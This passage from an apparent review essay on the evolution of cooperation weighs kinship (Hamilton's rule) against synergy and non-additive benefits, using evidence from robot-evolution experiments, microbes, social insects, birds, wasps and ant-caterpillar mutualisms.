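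Part of this result was guaranteed, because the experimenters wrote the rule that turned food into offspring. The robots' genetics could still have made Hamilton's rule fail, but it held. Hamilton's rule normally assumes that mutations have small, separate effects, while in these robots about 40 per cent of the mutations tested changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effects of many also depended on the robot's other genes.

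However, the experiment left out the interaction benefit (d). The value of a shared item did not depend on whether the recipients also shared, and Waibel and colleagues state that there were no synergistic effects. The failure at r = 0 is therefore evidence against synergy only if synergy means a high b/c. Under Queller's rule, unrelated robots could have kept sharing once it was common, if two sharers had earned a large enough bonus together. Nobody seems to have tested this. The experiment would need to vary d as a third parameter and include populations that start with few sharers as well as with many.

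### When benefits do not simply add up

The benefits of cooperation in microbes often depend on how many others cooperate. Jeff Smith, David Van Dyken and Peter Zee extended Hamilton's rule in 2010 to cover such cases and measured its terms in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather in clumps and turn into spores. These non-additive effects made the cooperation very hard for cheats to exploit. Selection depended less on relatedness than on finer details of how cooperators were distributed among groups.

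An invented example shows how those details can matter. Suppose that 20 per cent of a population cooperates, at a cost of 4 units each. In one version, 40 per cent of the groups are half cooperators and the rest have none. In the other, about 9 per cent of the groups consist entirely of cooperators, and cooperators make up an eighth of every other group. Relatedness is 0.375 in both. If each member receives 10 units multiplied by the share of cooperators in its group, cooperators receive on average 3.75 units more than defectors. This is less than the cost, so cooperators decline in both versions.

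Now suppose that members receive the full 10 units if more than 60 per cent of their group cooperates, and otherwise nothing. In the first version, no group passes the threshold, so cooperators lose 4 units. In the second, three in seven cooperators are in a group that does, so cooperators receive 4.3 units on average, give up 4, and spread. Relatedness and the maximum benefit are the same in both versions. The outcome still depends on assortment, but r alone no longer measures whether enough cooperators are in groups that pass the threshold.

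In microbes, the effects of social behaviour often depend on interactions between a strain and its neighbours. Smith and Inglis (2021), in *Evaluating kin and group selection as tools for quantitative analysis*, reanalysed 80 datasets from 20 studies that mixed two strains of a microbe in different proportions. Models with one fixed cost and one fixed benefit nearly always fitted the data badly and could predict negative numbers of cells. Adding the interactions improved the fit, and they were sometimes the largest social effect in the data.

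This is encouraging for Jaffe, who equates synergy with non-additive benefits, but non-additive effects also include discounting and harm. In one of the *Myxococcus* experiments, a strain that had evolved in the laboratory prevented its ancestor from forming spores. In many of the data sets, mixing had a large effect on which strain did better but little effect on total group growth. Where microbes shared enzymes or iron-collecting molecules, the social effects were often small compared with how well each strain grew regardless of the others.

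A cooperator can also do better by keeping more of what it makes. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew yeast that breaks down sucrose outside the cell alongside cheats that only consumed the resulting sugars. After about 200 generations, the cooperators had become more common in every line. They had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably let them take up more of the sugar before it drifted away.

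*No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation* examined bacteria in copper-contaminated compost, where some of them released molecules that bind the metal. In compost without its natural community of microbes, nonproducers grew much faster when relatedness was low, presumably because they had more producers to exploit. With the community present, relatedness did not affect their growth, probably because the molecules also benefited other species, which makes relatedness within one species a poor guide to who benefits.

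Even so, relatedness seems to matter over a wide range of natural conditions. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, compared human gut species and found that those living among closer relatives had more genes for cooperative behaviour. The gut is a complex community, so the compost result can't be the general rule. The comparison is still a correlation, and we can't tell from it whether an equal proportional change in benefits would have had more effect than one in relatedness.

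### Monogamy and the origin of insect societies

In animals, the best-known evidence that relatedness promotes cooperation comes from the mating habits of insects. Jacobus Boomsma argued that workers evolve most easily when a queen mates with one male for life, because even the slightest advantage in raising siblings instead of offspring is then enough to favor helping. William Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2008 by reconstructing the family tree of ants, bees and wasps. In all eight lineages that had independently evolved a worker caste, the ancestral queens appeared to have mated only once.

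*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that most ancestral species in this part of the tree probably mated singly anyway. If 90 per cent of them did, there would be a 43 per cent chance that eight lineages chosen at random were all single-mating. If only half did, the chance would be 0.4 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how common single mating was among species that lived more than a hundred million years ago, which is hard to know.

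Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, note that monogamy is associated with help for siblings in insects, birds and mammals. They also revisited a mathematical model that had found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. That model had considered only genes that made either all workers sterile or none. When they allowed for intermediate effects and more realistic life histories, monogamy did favour sterility.

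*Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* points out that multiple mating later evolved in 22 separate groups of ants, lowering relatedness within their colonies without ending cooperation. By then many workers could no longer mate, so they had little chance of leaving to breed and the cost of helping was small. This resembles the difference between starting cooperation and keeping it going in Queller's rule, although here the cost has changed as well as the share of cooperators.

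### Groups that gain from being different

Queens may mate with several males partly because mixed colonies work better. The biologist Peter Nonacs calls the benefits of unlike individuals living together "social heterosis", by analogy with the vigour of crossbred plants. Some workers might be better at collecting pollen and others at collecting nectar, or a disease that kills one father's daughters might spare another's.

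Social heterosis undermines the usual way of comparing the drivers, because the benefit (b) then depends on relatedness (r). Suppose that help is worth 20(1 − r) to the recipient and costs 4:

| Relatedness (r) | Benefit (b) | rb | Does rb exceed 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 0 | No |
| **1/4** | 15 | 3.75 | No |
| **1/2** | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| **3/4** | 5 | 3.75 | No |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | No |

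Helping is worthwhile when relatedness (r) is 1/2, but not when it is 1/4 or 3/4. Experimenters who tested only half of this range would therefore conclude that kinship promotes cooperation or that it hinders it, depending on which half they chose.

In *Go High or Go Low?* (2017), Nonacs simulated 400 insect nests whose queens could evolve to mate with between one and seven males, and whose workers could evolve to move between nests. Colonies could benefit from either close kinship or diversity. Populations usually ended up with either high or low relatedness, and seldom in between. Nonacs assumed the formulas for both benefits and varied their relative size, so the simulation explains why insect societies might split in two directions but can't show which benefit is larger in nature.

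Some evidence supports the diversity benefit. Colonies of harvester ants grow faster when their workers are less closely related, and diverse colonies of another ant, *Temnothorax longispinosus*, are more productive. In paper wasps, nests were larger when the founding females were less related, though that result rests on eight data points. According to *A high recombination rate in eusocial Hymenoptera*, multiple mating and multiple queens tend not to occur together across 241 species, as one would expect if they are alternative ways of getting a diverse colony. These are all correlations, and vigorous colonies may differ in other ways.

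Yuko Ulrich and colleagues showed in 2018 that large groups can also gain without genetic diversity. They studied the clonal raider ant, whose workers are genetically almost identical, by keeping workers of the same age in groups of up to 16 and tracking them automatically. A division of labour appeared in groups as small as six, and larger groups raised more young per ant and kept conditions in the colony more stable. In their mathematical model, the greater stability came mostly from group size and less from the division of labour, which Jaffe treats as the main source of synergy.

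The ant experiment clearly shows that synergy can arise in very small groups. It is weaker evidence on whether synergy drives cooperation, because relatedness (r) is close to 1 in every group. When r is that high, selection favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper, and a worker gains almost nothing by leaving the job to her clones. To compare the drivers, someone would have to repeat the experiment with groups of mixed ancestry and check whether workers still contribute as much when the young belong to others.

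### Cooperation without kinship

Many animals cooperate with non-relatives. In 2013, Christina Riehl reviewed 213 bird species whose young receive care from more than two adults. Just over half bred in nuclear families, 30 per cent in groups that mixed relatives with non-relatives, and 15 per cent mainly with non-relatives. Species that always bred in groups were far more likely to breed with non-relatives than species that could breed alone. This fits Jaffe's view quite well, since a bird that can hardly breed alone has the most to gain from breeding in a group.

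Jaffe writes that social behaviour in wasps benefits non-relatives more often than relatives. The paper wasp *Polistes dominula* is perhaps the most striking case. Queller and others reported in 2000 that 35 per cent of the females sharing a new nest were unrelated, even though one of them laid nearly all the eggs. Subordinates can still benefit from helping unrelated females, because a subordinate takes over the nest if the dominant female dies. Ellouise Leadbeater and colleagues found in 2011 that subordinates produced more offspring of their own, on average, than females who nested alone.

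Over a lifetime, then, these wasps gave nothing up by helping. Unlike sterile workers or robots that give away their food, they were not altruists, so their helping did not require relatedness. Cooperation among unrelated birds and wasps is strong evidence that not all cooperation depends on kinship. But it is not evidence that a large enough benefit can replace kinship when helping is altruistic, and in the robots such a benefit could not.

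The helper's return still has to depend on its helping. If a subordinate wasp could idle on the nest and inherit it just as often, idlers would do best. Queller (2011) explains in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* that this link can arise in two ways in partnerships between species. In partner choice, cooperators seek out cooperators. In partner fidelity feedback, a helped partner thrives and gives more back. For example, an alga that supplies its fungus with carbon may live in a healthier lichen as a result. Both mechanisms direct help towards those who give it, without requiring the partners to share a gene.

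Sanctions can also keep cooperation stable. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues studied soybeans, which house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. They forced some of the bacteria to "cheat" by surrounding the roots with nitrogen-free air. These bacteria reproduced about half as much, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen supply. Bacteria that provide nothing to such a plant lose much of what they would gain by saving effort, so the partnership can be stable without kinship or an unusually large gain.

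Jaffe's own example of ants and butterflies probably works partly in this way. Many caterpillars in the family that includes the blues and hairstreaks feed ants a sugary liquid, and the ants protect them from predators. Jaffe and Frances Osborn compared these species on an evolutionary tree and found that cooperation was much more common than exploitation. Adult butterflies fly away to breed, so the same lineages seldom stay together for generations as they do in ant farming. But ants can desert a caterpillar that stops feeding them, so each caterpillar's protection depends on what it provides.

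Some related caterpillar species take the ants' protection or food and give little in return, although a fair exchange would presumably be just as valuable to them. So the value of the exchange does not by itself explain which species cooperate. Researchers could reduce a caterpillar's sugar supply and record how soon the ants leave, then repeat the test near a nest short of food, where the sugar is worth more. This would test whether the ants respond differently to cheating when they have more to gain from the partnership. Kinship could not affect the result, because ants and caterpillars are not kin.
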